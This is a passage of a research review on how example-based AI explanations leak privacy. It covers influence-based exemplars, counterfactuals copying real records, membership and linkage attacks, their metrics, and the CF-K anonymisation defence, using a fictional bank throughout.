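# Privacy leakage from explanations that show training examples or retrieved documents

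## How explanations by example work and how leakage is measured

An example-based explanation justifies an AI system's output by showing data records, such as the past cases that most influenced a prediction, or a similar person who received the opposite decision. Much of the method's appeal is that many people find a concrete case easier to follow than a table of coefficients. But the records often describe real people, and anyone who reads the explanation may learn that a particular person is in the data, discover that person's income or illness, or work out whose record is shown. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) reviews 57 studies from 2019 to 2024 and describes a conflict between AI developers' aims of being open about decisions and protecting the confidentiality of the people in the data.

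Lending illustrates the conflict well because lenders owe their customers reasons. If a bank's model rejects a loan application in the European Union, the customer can demand to know how the decision was made. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a mobile phone operator in Austria that had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The Court held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data went into the score and how they were used. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, but it could be appropriate to state how far a change in the data would have changed the result. If the answer contains other people's protected data, the company must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. According to Mondaq's *Consumer Credit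 Directive II*, a newer EU directive on consumer credit adds a right to a clear explanation of an automated creditworthiness assessment. Member states must apply the directive from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023).

American lenders can disclose much less. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on refusal notices, a lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, but a reason as short as "length of residence" is enough, and the lender need not explain how or why that factor counted against the applicant. Neither the European judgment nor the American commentary requires a lender to show anyone another customer's record, though a lender that explains by example might do so anyway.

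### What the refused customer might see

The bank could show the past loans that most influenced the refusal. Influence functions, a statistical method, estimate how much each training record contributed to a given prediction. The explanation lists the top few records, one of which might describe a borrower of the same age and similar income who stopped paying after a year. Each is an exemplar, a real record shown as part of an explanation, and comes from the training data, which here means the files of earlier borrowers.

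The bank could also show a counterfactual explanation, a record similar to the customer's own for which the model gives the other decision. For example, the bank might tell the customer that the loan would have been approved if their yearly income had been €4,000 higher and everything else had stayed the same. Some methods generate such a record by adjusting the customer's own values until the decision changes. Others search the training data for the most similar person who got the loan and show that person's record, which is called a native counterfactual. The two kinds can look the same, so the customer can't tell whether the record belongs to a real person.

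A chatbot in the bank's app would answer in prose. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches relevant documents from a collection, called the retrieval store, and places them in a language model's prompt. The model then writes an answer, which may cite or quote the documents. The bank's store could hold lending rules, which aren't about any particular person, but also letters, caseworkers' notes and old complaints. The language model doesn't need to have been trained on any of these documents, and the bank can add or delete one overnight.

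Many commercial services return feature attributions instead of records. These are scores for how much each input feature raised or lowered the output. Some methods alter or mask features and measure how the output changes. LIME, one of the best known, fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour around the customer's record. Other methods compute gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each input. Allana and colleagues note that researchers find attributions useful but lay users find them hard to understand.

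The type of explanation makes a large difference to privacy. Attributions are numbers about the customer's own record, so an attacker would have to infer information about anyone else from them. An exemplar shows another person's record directly. Generated counterfactuals fall in between, because they show an artificial record whose values still depend on the people in the training data.

### Membership, attributes and identity

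Membership inference means trying to determine whether a given record was in a training set or retrieval store. In an example from Allana and colleagues, an adversary uses someone's age, gender and medical conditions to find out whether that person was in the training data of a disease-detection model. If so, the person quite likely has the disease.

The harm from revealing membership alone depends on the dataset. Learning that a man's record is in a bank's loan files reveals that he once applied for a loan, while learning that it is in a registry of HIV patients reveals his diagnosis, even if the attacker sees none of the record's fields. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) make the same point in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* about addiction treatment programmes and mental health studies, where everyone in the dataset shares one confidential value, so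 knowing that someone is in it reveals that value.

Attribute inference means working out a person's private attribute from what a system releases. In experiments by Vasisht Duddu and Antoine Boutet, a classifier predicted people's race or sex from feature attributions. This worked even when the model under attack had never received the sensitive column, because other columns correlate with it. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a "systematization of knowledge" on privacy attacks through explanations, add that such results need to be compared with the base rate, because an attacker who guesses the most common value for everyone is already right fairly often.

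Linkage means matching a nameless record to a known person. Suppose the bank shows its refused customer a native counterfactual describing a 34-year-old woman who works as a vet in a certain small town, along with her income and approved loan. A neighbour may recognise her from her age, sex, job and town. Age, sex and town are quasi-identifiers, publicly known attributes that can identify a person in combination. The k-anonymity rule requires every released combination of quasi-identifiers to match at least k people in the data. In this case linkage also allows the other two inferences, since a neighbour who recognises the woman learns both her income and that she was in the training data.

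Jebreel and colleagues doubt that membership inference is usually a serious threat. If a dataset is only a sample of a population, an attacker who finds a matching record cannot be sure that it belongs to the target, because other people may share the details the attacker knows. If the dataset covers everyone, as a census does, membership is not secret. They worry that developers who overrate the threat will adopt defences such as differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any output, and will lose accuracy for little gain. Their argument is strong for the attacks they review, which infer membership from a model's predictions, but weaker for exemplars, because the attacker can read the confidential fields directly and may need only enough detail to recognise one person.

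### Measuring an attack

A membership attack typically scores every candidate record and labels those above a threshold as members. Lowering the threshold finds more members but also mislabels more non-members. This trade-off is measured by the true positive rate, which is the share of members that the attack finds, and the false positive rate, which is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members.

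Researchers have often summarized an attack's success in a single number, such as balanced accuracy or AUC. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers on a test set with equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing scores 50%. AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, and is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

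Balanced accuracy and AUC are both averages, and averages can hide the people who are most exposed. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two imaginary attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for the rest. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about any given user. The two have the same balanced accuracy, and A's AUC is barely above 0.5, yet A completely exposes one person in a thousand while B is practically useless.

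Balanced accuracy can also overstate how well an attack identifies training examples. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures and tried a simple attack, which guesses that a picture was in the training set if the model's error on it is low. The attack's balanced accuracy was 60%. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest error, where the attack was most confident of membership, it was right only 48% of the time. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found no members. It was good at recognising non-members, since every picture in the 1% with the highest error was from outside the training set.

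They recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low fixed false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and much later work does this. Oksuz and colleagues ask for the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate as a minimum, and at 0.1% or lower when the test set is large enough. With 1,000 non-members, a 0.1% false positive rate means only one is wrongly classified as a member, so a single unusual record can change the result.

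Even this measure leaves out how rare members are. Jebreel and colleagues therefore ask for precision, the share of accusations that are correct, given a prior probability p that a candidate is a member:

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Take 10,000 people of whom 1,000 are members, and an attack that finds 5% of members at a 1% false positive rate. It accuses 50 members and 90 outsiders, so barely more than a third of its accusations are right. Jebreel and colleagues set the bar at 95% precision with p at 10%. No attack can clear that at a 1% false positive rate: one that found all 1,000 members would still accuse 90 outsiders, for a precision of 92%. At 0.1% it would have to find about 17% of the members.

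Carlini and colleagues prefer to report the two rates on their own, because the proportion of members may be unknown. The disagreement is partly about who the attacker is. An attacker searching a whole city starts with a low p, while a relative who already suspects that a man attends a particular clinic starts with a high p and may need only a fairly weak attack to settle the question.

Oksuz and colleagues find that, across studies, outliers and hard-to-learn records leak more than the rest, so they want researchers to report how leakage varies from record to record. If an attack first selects vulnerable people, the paper describing it should also report how many people the attack skipped.

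### What the explanation adds

A successful attack on a system that gives explanations does not prove that the explanations are to blame. The prediction alone might have been enough. Oksuz and colleagues define marginal leakage as the attack's success with the explanation minus its success without it:

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

Here M is the measure of success, A the attack, o the prediction, e the explanation, K what the attacker knew beforehand and Q the number of queries. Everything except e has to stay the same on both sides. At the bank, this would mean running the same attack twice against the same model, with the same background knowledge and number of loan applications, once with explanations and once with only "approved" or "refused".

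Few studies include such a clean comparison. One attack in their survey, by Han Liu and colleagues, uses attributions to find the most important pixels of an image, alters them, and measures how fast the model's confidence falls. It reaches an AUC of about 0.92 and finds 2.2% to 3.7% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate. A version that altered image regions without using any explanation also beat older attacks by a wide margin, so some of the success comes from the new procedure, and the headline figures overstate how much the attributions leaked.

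In the same study, the attack still reached an AUC of 0.87 to 0.89 against MemGuard, a defence that adds noise to a model's confidence scores but leaves its explanations unchanged. A bank that adds noise to its credit scores but still explains them in full therefore leaves the explanations open to attack.

### How an attacker gets hold of an explanation

Papers on these attacks usually call the attacker's access "black-box" or "white-box", depending on whether the attacker can see inside the model. Oksuz and colleagues find this too coarse. A service that returns a bare "refused" and one that returns a detailed explanation with every answer both count as black boxes. They sort attacks instead by the path along which the explanation reaches the attacker:

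- Target-released: the attacker sends a query and the service returns the explanation, as it would to any customer.
- Attacker-derived: the attacker builds an explanation from the service's predictions, for instance by training a copy of the model and explaining the copy. Switching off the explanation feature does not prevent this.
- Secondary disclosure: the service explains a decision to the right person, and the attacker later obtains that report through a leak, a theft or careless sharing.
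- Privileged access: the attacker uses quantities that normally only developers or auditors see, such as influence scores computed from the model's internals.
- Released global artifact: the owner publishes a simplified model that imitates the whole system, and the attacker can study it without any limit on queries.

*XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attack that needs only one request per person when the target releases LIME explanations. It relies on the tendency of training records to lie farther from a model's decision boundary, the line where "refused" turns into "approved". Earlier attacks located that line by sending many altered copies of a record. LIME's linear formula already contains an estimate of the line's position, so the attacker can calculate a record's distance from it using one explanation. The attacker must first set a threshold with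 about 30 records whose membership is known (100 work better), and these can be hard to obtain. Success rates reach 0.95 in the best case. Even so, an earlier study by Reza Shokri and colleagues had found no useful membership signal in LIME, and a cap on queries does little to stop an attack that needs only one per person.

In *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, Babaei, Wang and Lautraite (2026) infer membership from a set of counterfactuals alone, without access to the model that produced them. An attacker might therefore need only a leaked folder of old refusal letters.

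Oksuz and colleagues also ask researchers to name three parties: the caller who sends the query, the data subject whose record the system explains, and the adversary. On the target-released path, one person often fills all three roles, as when an attacker applies for a loan and studies the reply. In secondary disclosure, different people hold these roles. An attacker can use its own queries to learn how a service's explanations relate to its inputs, then use a stranger's report to reconstruct what the stranger submitted. This can work even if the stranger's record was never in the training data, so protecting the training data would not help.

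Explanations by example involve another person, whose record is shown to the caller. When the bank gives a refused customer a native counterfactual, the customer is both the caller and the data subject, and may be honest. The explanation exposes an earlier borrower, who did not request it and probably does not know it exists.

The survey contains little about that borrower. It compares 25 attack studies, with a cutoff of 2 August 2026. Thirteen cover model extraction, nine cover membership inference and four cover reconstruction of records or attributes, with one study counted under two of these headings. Model extraction means copying the model, which harms its owner more directly than the people in the data. Oksuz and colleagues discuss linkage as a related problem but leave it out of the comparison, whereas Allana and colleagues include one linkage attack and classify it as reconstruction.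 The survey's only entry on influence scores assumes privileged access, and the survey hardly covers text and language-model interfaces.

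## Explanations that show the most influential training records

A bank that explains a refusal by listing earlier loans has to choose which ones to show. A common choice is the loans whose removal from the training data would change the prediction most. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019), Shokri, Strobel and Zick tested privacy attacks on explanations of this kind. The fifth version of their preprint, from July 2020, has the full results. A later version concentrates on feature attributions, which may be why Oksuz and colleagues list the study only under attributions in their survey.

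The influence of a training record x on the prediction for a person y is

I_y(x) = L(y, θ) − L(y, θ₋ₓ)

where L is the loss, θ is the model trained on all the data, and θ₋ₓ is the same model trained again without x. The loss in these experiments is the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer, so the size of the influence is how far the predicted probability moves. If the bank's model puts a customer's risk of default at 62%, and the figure drops to 55% when the bank retrains without one earlier borrower, that borrower's influence has a size of 0.07. The explanation shows the k records with the largest influence in either direction, typically five.

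Retraining once per record is too slow for most models. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to machine learning in 2017, estimate the effect from a single trained model, using the expression

−∇L(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

∇L(x) measures how strongly and in which direction x pulls on the model's parameters, and ∇L(y) measures how the loss for y changes when the parameters move. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it determines how far the parameters move in response to a pull. Shokri and colleagues used logistic regression, which is so simple that retraining the model for every record took less time than computing the approximation.

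### When a record explains its own prediction

Suppose an attacker has a borrower's details and wants to know whether the bank trained its model on them. The attacker submits the details as a new application and reads the explanation. If the explanation shows the same record, the borrower was in the training data.

This often works because training fits the model to each record. When x and y are the same record, the two gradients in the formula are identical, so the record shifts the model in a direction that its own prediction is sensitive to. Another record can still have more influence if it shifts the model much more. For example, the record of a high-income borrower who defaulted for no visible reason may influence an ordinary borrower's prediction more than the ordinary borrower's own record does.

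Shokri and colleagues submitted every training record from three datasets and counted how often each one appeared among the top k records returned for it. The Adult data come from the 1994 US census, and the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The Hospital data describe diabetic patients at 130 US hospitals, and the model predicts whether they will be readmitted within 30 days. The Dog/Fish data are photographs that a pretrained network had converted into 2,048 numbers each. They trained each model on data from 2,000 people or on 1,800 photographs, and ran every experiment ten times.

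| Share of training records that explain themselves | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 10% | 21% | 28% |
| Dog/Fish | 16% | 24% | 28% |
| Hospital | 33% | 63% | 75% |

A record from outside the training data can never appear in the list, so the test produces no false positives unless two people have identical details. With five records shown, it finds between 21% and 63% of members at a false positive rate of zero, which few membership attacks come close to. The same team's attacks on feature attributions performed very poorly on the Adult and Hospital data, although those attacks were run on neural networks.

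A larger training set gives only modest protection. As the dataset grows, the share of records returned as explanations for their own predictions falls slowly, but the number of people exposed rises. If the service also shows influence scores, it may reveal the membership of people whose own records aren't returned, because their top scores follow a different distribution from those of non-members. Shokri and colleagues observed this difference but did not build an attack that uses it.

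### Why outliers and minorities are more exposed

The researchers repeatedly found odd photographs among those returned as explanations, such as a bear, a bird and a beaver eating fish, all labelled as fish. They then compared how often records from different groups appeared in their own explanations when each explanation showed five training records (k = 5). In the Dog/Fish data, this happened for 84% of bird photographs, which made up 0.6% of the data, against 24% of all photographs. In the Hospital data, it happened for every child under ten, against 63% of all patients.

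Unusual records have more influence on a model's predictions because few others resemble them. A model learns what to predict for a four-year-old diabetic largely from the handful of young children in the data, so deleting one of them changes the prediction a lot, while deleting one of several hundred similar 60-year-olds has little effect on predictions for that group. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) treats memorisation, which is how much a model depends on having seen an example to get that example right, as a form of self-influence.

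But being in a minority does not always raise the risk. In the Adult data at k = 5, explanations for people of Asian or Pacific Islander descent included the person's own record 40% of the time, about twice the overall rate. The figure was only 16% for Black people and 1% for people under 20. Almost nobody under 20 earns more than $50,000, so the model can easily predict their income without depending on any one person's record. The people exposed are those whose outcomes are hard to predict from other people's records. Some of the group figures also rest on very few people. Children under ten, for example, were 0.2% of the Hospital data, or about four in each training set.

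A bank could refuse to show such records, but they may be the most relevant ones for the next applicant in the same position, who would then get a worse explanation. Shokri and colleagues conclude that minorities face either a loss of privacy or worse explanations.

### Recovering the training set without knowing anyone in it

The self-explanation test requires the attacker to already have a candidate's record. A more ambitious attacker starts without any records and tries to collect as many training records as possible. Random queries recover few of them. After 1,000 random queries that each returned ten records, Shokri and colleagues had less than 2% of the Dog/Fish data and about 3% of the Hospital data. The explanations kept returning the same few records, especially mislabelled ones near the border between classes, which influence predictions almost everywhere.

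Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation*, measured a similar concentration in a small image network. For one fixed prediction, most of 100 training images had an influence close to zero, while a few had up to a million times more. To see more of the data, an attacker has to keep those few records out of the explanations.

**Sampling where known records have no influence.** Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of a person's features, w·y + b, and turns it into a probability. Removing record x changes the weights slightly, to w₋ₓ and b₋ₓ. The record therefore has no influence on any query y for which

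w·y + b = w₋ₓ·y + b₋ₓ

This is a single linear equation. With two features, say income and age, its solutions form a line across the plane of possible applicants. With 100 features they form a flat space of 99 dimensions. The attack works as follows:

1. Query a random point and note the record x that comes back.
2. Query points very close to it, which return the same record with slightly different influence scores, and use the scores to solve for w₋ₓ and b₋ₓ.
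3. Work out the space in which x has no influence.
4. Pick the next query from inside that space. Since x cannot be the most influential record there, a new one comes back.

Each record the attack finds adds an equation and removes a dimension, so the attack can find at most about as many records as there are features. Dog/Fish has more features than photographs, and the attack recovered 1,790 of its 1,800 photographs. Adult has 104 features and Hospital has 127, and the attack recovered 4.6% and 4.0% of their records, respectively.

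Several practical limits make the Dog/Fish result less alarming. The attack used one query per feature for every record, or about 3.7 million queries for the 1,790 photographs. It needs exact influence scores as well as the records. With data about people, many of its queries would also contain impossible values, such as a marital status of 0.37, so a bank that checks applications for plausible values would reject them. The proof covers only logistic regression, though Shokri and colleagues expect that the same principle could work against more complicated models.

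The other method, **walking the influence graph**, takes less work. The attacker submits each returned record as a new query. In the graph, arrows run from every training record to the k records that explain its prediction. The following invented example has five borrowers and k = 2.

| Record submitted | Records in the explanation |
|---|---|
| Ana | Ana, Ben |
| Ben | Ben, Carla |
| Carla | Ana, Ben |
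| David | Ana, Carla |
| Eva | Eva, Ben |

An attacker who reaches Ana's record can submit it to get Ben's, then submit Ben's to get Carla's. Submitting Carla's record reveals nothing new, because it leads back to Ana and Ben. The three records form a strongly connected component, a group in which every member can be reached from every other, so an attacker who reaches any one of them can collect all three.

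No explanation includes David's record, so no walk can reach him. Eva's record appears only in the explanation of her own prediction, so someone who already has her details can confirm that she is in the data, but a walk that starts from any other borrower can't reach her.

The real graphs, for k = 5, look similar on a larger scale. The table also includes sampling results where known records have no influence.

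| | Dog/Fish | Adult | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 2,048 | 104 | 127 |
| Training records | 1,800 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Found by zero-influence sampling (average) | 1,790 | 91.5 | 81.1 |
| Largest connected component | 50 | 167 | 228 |
| Records in no training record's explanation | 1,364 (76%) | 1,568 (78%) | 727 (36%) |

A walk from a random starting record usually collects slightly more records than the largest component contains, or about 8% of Adult and 11% of Hospital. This is two to three times as much as zero-influence sampling recovered, using a few hundred queries instead of about 10,000. Every query after the first is a real person's record, so checking for implausible applications would not catch these queries.

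Most records in these graphs are in David's or Eva's position. In the Hospital data, 1,273 patients appear in at least one explanation, but the largest component holds only 228. The number of patients who appear in their own explanations is very close to 1,273, which suggests that many of them appear in few others.

An attacker who only walks the graph can't reach David, but a query that matches no training record can still reveal him. Zero-influence sampling recovered nearly all of Dog/Fish this way, even though three quarters of the photographs appear in no photograph's explanation, including their own. Which method works better depends largely on the number of features. When there are many features and few records, the attacker can take almost any record and find a query for which it is the most influential. With few features, the attacker soon runs out of such queries, and walking the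 graph recovers more.

These attacks can reveal whole records, with every field that the service displays. A mechanism that sometimes prints a real record word for word cannot be differentially private with respect to that record, as a later section explains. Shokri and colleagues offered no defence and wrote that it was unclear how anyone could guarantee the safety of explanations by example.

### Self-influence as a membership test

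The only influence-based attack in the survey by Oksuz and colleagues uses the formula without any explanation reaching a user. Cohen and Giryes, in *Membership Inference Attack Using Self Influence Functions*, compute a candidate's influence on its own loss:

I_SIF(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Cohen and Giryes label z a member if the score falls inside a narrow interval and the model classifies z correctly. Members score close to zero, while outsiders can have very large scores. This is compatible with the finding that members tend to be influential on their own predictions, because Shokri and colleagues rank members against each other on one prediction, while Cohen and Giryes compare members with outsiders. A well-trained model already fits its members, so their gradients and scores are tiny. An outsider that the model handles badly has a large gradient, and its score estimates the large effect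 of adding it to the training data.

On networks trained with 25,000 images, the attack had a balanced accuracy of 78% on CIFAR-10, 95% on CIFAR-100 and 96% on Tiny ImageNet, three standard collections of small pictures. On CIFAR-10, it recognised almost all members but also labelled 45% of non-members as members. An ordinary attack that used only the model's outputs did slightly better on two of the three collections, with 79% on CIFAR-10 and 98% on Tiny ImageNet, so the influence score added little or nothing for these large training sets. It helped more with small training sets. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the influence-based attack reached 95%, against 90% for the best other attack.

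The attack requires privileged access to the model's parameters and its first and second derivatives. Someone who downloads a model with public weights has the parameters, but would also need suitable data to estimate H. Training with differential privacy reduced the attack's success to 52% or 53%, even with a very loose setting of ε = 50, but made the models much less accurate.

### What the value of one person's data reveals about others

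Influence scores are also used for data valuation, which measures how much each record contributes to a model so that a company can pay the people who supplied the data. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Mayo Clinic platform where patients submit parts of their medical records and life-science companies pay for access. Each patient would receive a score for their own data and would not see anyone else's record.

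The score still depends on everyone else. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages how much a record improves the model's accuracy when it joins groups of other records:

φ_z = (1/N) Σₖ C(N−1, k−1)⁻¹ Σ_S [v(S ∪ {z}) − v(S)]

N is the number of records, C(N−1, k−1) is the number of groups of k − 1 other records, S is each of those groups in turn, and v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on S.

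A model that copies the diagnosis of the most similar patient in its data is tested on one new patient. With no data, it guesses and is right half the time. If Ana is the only patient in the data and her diagnosis matches the new patient's, she raises the accuracy from 0.5 to 1, so her value is 0.5. If Ben, who has the same diagnosis, is also in the data, Ana adds 0.5 when she joins before him and nothing when she joins after him, so her value falls to the average, 0.25. Ana can tell from her own value that someone like her is in the data.

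Wang and colleagues turned this into a membership attack on KNN-Shapley, a fast version of the method for models that predict from the K nearest records. Across nine datasets and eight values of K, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.50 to 0.77, and most results were below 0.65. These scores are much weaker evidence of membership than seeing the record itself. Wang and colleagues do not claim that their attack is the best possible, and they do not report how many members it finds at a low false positive rate. They also warn that several data owners could pool their scores.

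Their defence changes the model to use all records within a fixed distance instead of the K nearest. A person's value then depends on three counts: how many other records there are, how many lie within the distance, and how many of those have the right label. One person changes each count by at most one, so a little noise hides their effect. The private scores were still useful for finding mislabelled records. At ε = 0.1, a strict privacy setting, their AUC was between 0.82 and 0.93 on three datasets, while adding noise directly to KNN-Shapley gave an AUC of about 0.5.

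In their review of valuation methods, Fu and colleagues find that this threshold approach is the only one with a proven limit on how far one record can move the scores. Influence functions do badly because a few records have enormous scores, and noise large enough to hide those is larger than the typical score. Some methods can use a model whose training was itself private. Fu and colleagues tried this with TracIn, which adds up a record's effect over the course of training, and found that only 46% to 52% of the 100 most influential images were the same with and without the noise. Even then, the guarantee applies when someone asks about a record they already hold, not when the service picks records out of the private data and shows them, as the bank's explanation does.

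Scores can also leak information about private records that are never in the training set. In *Curation Leaks* (2026), Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues study developers who use a small private collection only to select useful public data. Suppose a hospital scores every public scan by its similarity to the closest patient's scan, and publishes the scores. An attacker who has a person's scan can compute its similarity to each public scan. If a public scan's score is 0.93 and the person's scan has a similarity of exactly 0.93 to it, the person's scan probably produced the score. If the similarity is 0.97, the person's scan cannot be in the collection, because the score would then be at least 0.97. Methods that average influence over all the private records leak less, but they remain highly vulnerable when the collection is small, as it often is in medicine.

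### Influence scores for language models

Developers can now compute approximate influence scores for large language models. *Under the Influence* (2026) tests whether these scores find the right training data. A document may score highly because of a feature that only correlates with the relevant one, and earlier evaluations on pretraining data did not check for this. Such errors do not reduce the privacy risk, because showing a letter exposes its writer even if the letter is irrelevant.

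There appears to be no published privacy attack on the output of a tool that shows the most influential training records. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) notes that researchers have only very recently begun to examine explicit threats to attribution, and studies participants who manipulate the scores. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) uses influence to study how language models memorise text, partly to assess privacy risks, but does not consider an attacker who reads the scores. A later section covers the separate case of tools that trace a model's text back to matching training documents.

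The self-explanation test would be easy to adapt to language models. A researcher could fine-tune a model on private letters, submit each letter to the attribution tool, and count how often the tool returns that same letter among its top five results. Until someone does this, the best figures on how often an influential training record appears in its own explanation come from logistic regression models trained on at most 2,000 records.

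## Counterfactual explanations that copy a real person's record

A counterfactual explanation can disclose another person's record as fully as a list of influential training records does, even though it seems to concern only the customer who asked for it. In *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations*, Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022) call the resulting threat an explanation linkage attack and illustrate it with a fictional bank.

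### How Lisa learns Fiona's income

Lisa is 21 and single, lives in Brussels and earns $50,000 a year. The bank's model refuses her application for credit, and she asks what would have changed the decision. To answer, the bank searches its training data for the most similar person whom the model accepts. The data hold five men and these five women:

| Person | Age | City | Income | Relationship status | Model's decision |
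|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiona | 24 | Antwerp | $60,000 | Single | Accept |
| Gina | 27 | Antwerp | $80,000 | Married | Accept |
| Ingrid | 26 | Antwerp | $60,000 | Single | Refuse |
| Hilda | 38 | Brussels | $60,000 | Widowed | Refuse |
| Jade | 50 | Brussels | $100,000 | Married | Accept |

The accepted person most similar to Lisa is Fiona. The bank leaves out Fiona's name and tells Lisa that she would have got the credit if she had been three years older, lived in Antwerp and earned $10,000 more.

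Lisa adds these differences to her own details and gets a 24-year-old in Antwerp who earns $60,000. The bank mentioned neither sex nor relationship status, so the other person must be a single woman, like Lisa. Only one 24-year-old woman in the data lives in Antwerp. If Lisa knows that Fiona is a customer, she now also knows Fiona's income and that Fiona is single. Giving only the differences hides nothing from Lisa, because she can add them to her own record.

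### What the attacker has to know

Goethals and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows the name, age, sex and city of everyone in the training data and wants to learn their private attributes.

They suggest that a voter list could supply the public details, but a voter list does not show who has borrowed from a particular bank. Fiona is the only 24-year-old woman from Antwerp in this small dataset, but the city has thousands, so Lisa can't tell from the list whether the record is Fiona's or a stranger's. Jebreel and colleagues raise the same doubt about any dataset that covers only part of a population. Lisa therefore needs another source, such as a colleague who heard Fiona talk about her loan.

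More detailed quasi-identifiers make this gap smaller. In a German credit dataset that Goethals and colleagues use, the quasi-identifiers include age, job, housing, property and length of residence, and 84% of people have a combination that is unique in the data. A neighbour may well know most of these details, and few other people in the same city would match all of them.

The attacker also has to know or guess that the bank shows real records. A generated counterfactual could happen to describe a 24-year-old in Antwerp, and Lisa would then mistake the invented income for Fiona's.

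Some attackers want one particular person's data, while others, such as a journalist who wants to prove that the bank is careless, would be content to identify anyone. The journalist can collect explanations until one fits a single known person. An attacker who wants Fiona's data has to get the bank to pick her record. One way would be to submit an invented application with Fiona's age, sex and city and an income low enough for a refusal, since her record would then probably be the most similar accepted one. Goethals and colleagues measure how many people are identifiable and how well a defence works, but they do not test this attack.

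### Why designers use real records anyway

Using real records solves several practical problems. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021), in *NICE*, list three things a company needs from a counterfactual method: it should find an explanation for every decision, work with any kind of model, and be fast. A lender that must give reasons for every refusal cannot use a method that sometimes finds none. Customs officers in Belgium, another of their examples, handle about 9.5 declarations every second, so they need a fast method. Looking up the nearest training record that received a different decision meets all three needs. The What-If Tool, an interactive program for inspecting models, does this.

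Real records are also plausible. A method that invents records may produce a counterfactual in which the customer is a 21-year-old with 15 years of work experience, whereas a real record contains a combination of values that at least one person has had. Goethals and colleagues measure plausibility as the distance from a counterfactual to the nearest training records. On the German credit data, the average distance to the five nearest was 2.64 for real records and between 3.54 and 3.81 for three methods that blend records. The comparison somewhat favours real records, since each one probably counts as its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero.

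NICE, the method Brughmans and colleagues propose, has four versions. The simplest returns the nearest real record whole. The other three copy values from that record into the customer's own, one at a time, until the decision changes. If a higher income alone gets Lisa accepted, her explanation describes a 21-year-old single woman in Brussels who earns $60,000, and nobody in the data matches that description. But if the model accepts her only after all three changes, she receives Fiona's record.

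In *NICE*, Brughmans and colleagues, including David Martens, wrote that counterfactuals let companies explain decisions without disclosing private data. About 18 months after the first version of that paper, Martens and his coauthors on another paper showed that the simplest form of the NICE algorithm does disclose such data.

### Widening the description until several people fit

To prevent the attack, Goethals and colleagues propose an algorithm called CF-K, which makes each explanation k-anonymous before the customer sees it. It replaces the exact values of quasi-identifiers with ranges or lists until at least k people in the training data match them.

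In the example, the accepted person most similar to Fiona is Gina, who is 27 and also lives in Antwerp. CF-K widens Fiona's age to 24–27 to cover both women, and the description then also fits Ingrid, who is 26. The bank now tells Lisa that she would have got the credit if she had been three to six years older, lived in Antwerp and earned $60,000. Lisa can no longer tell which of the three women the income belongs to.

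The income and relationship status are still Fiona's exact values. CF-K does not change them, on the assumption that nobody can look them up. However, an attacker who knows more about the three women can sometimes narrow down which of them the values belong to, as a later section explains.

The new advice may also be wrong. Ingrid is 26, single, lives in Antwerp and earns $60,000, exactly as the bank recommends, and the model refuses her. Goethals and colleagues therefore measure what they call pureness:

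pureness = combinations of values that get the desired decision / all combinations that the explanation covers

Lisa's explanation covers four combinations, one for each age from 24 to 27. The model accepts the first two and rejects the other two, perhaps because older applicants need a higher income to be accepted. The pureness is 2/4, or 50%. Real explanations can cover too many combinations to check, so the researchers test 100 random ones.

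A second measure, the normalized certainty penalty, captures how vague the explanation has become. For a number, it is the width of the range divided by the width of the whole range in the data. Ages in the example run from 23 to 70, so the penalty for age is

(27 − 24) / (70 − 23) = 0.064

Sex and city are still exact, so their penalty is zero, and the average over the three quasi-identifiers is 0.021, an information loss of about 2%. When a category such as city is generalized, the penalty is the share of all possible values that the explanation lists. If CF-K had generalized the city to "Antwerp or Brussels" in this two-city dataset, the penalty for city would have been 1, because the explanation would have given no information about the city.

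Finding the best way to widen a record is computationally hard, so CF-K searches for a good one instead. It first checks whether k people already share the counterfactual's quasi-identifiers. If they don't, it takes the most similar people with the desired decision (20 in the experiments), picks one at random and widens the record to include that person. It repeats this until k people fit. Then it tries adding or removing single values and keeps any change that improves the result without leaving fewer than k people who fit. Because some choices are random, CF-K runs the whole procedure several times and returns the best result.

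### What the protection costs

Goethals and colleagues tested CF-K on six datasets about people. They trained a model on 60% of each dataset. From the rest, they took up to 1,000 people with an unfavourable prediction and used the simplest version of NICE to find a real counterfactual for each. They then applied CF-K with k = 10. For comparison, they made the whole dataset 10-anonymous with Mondrian, a standard algorithm, and took counterfactuals from the anonymised data.

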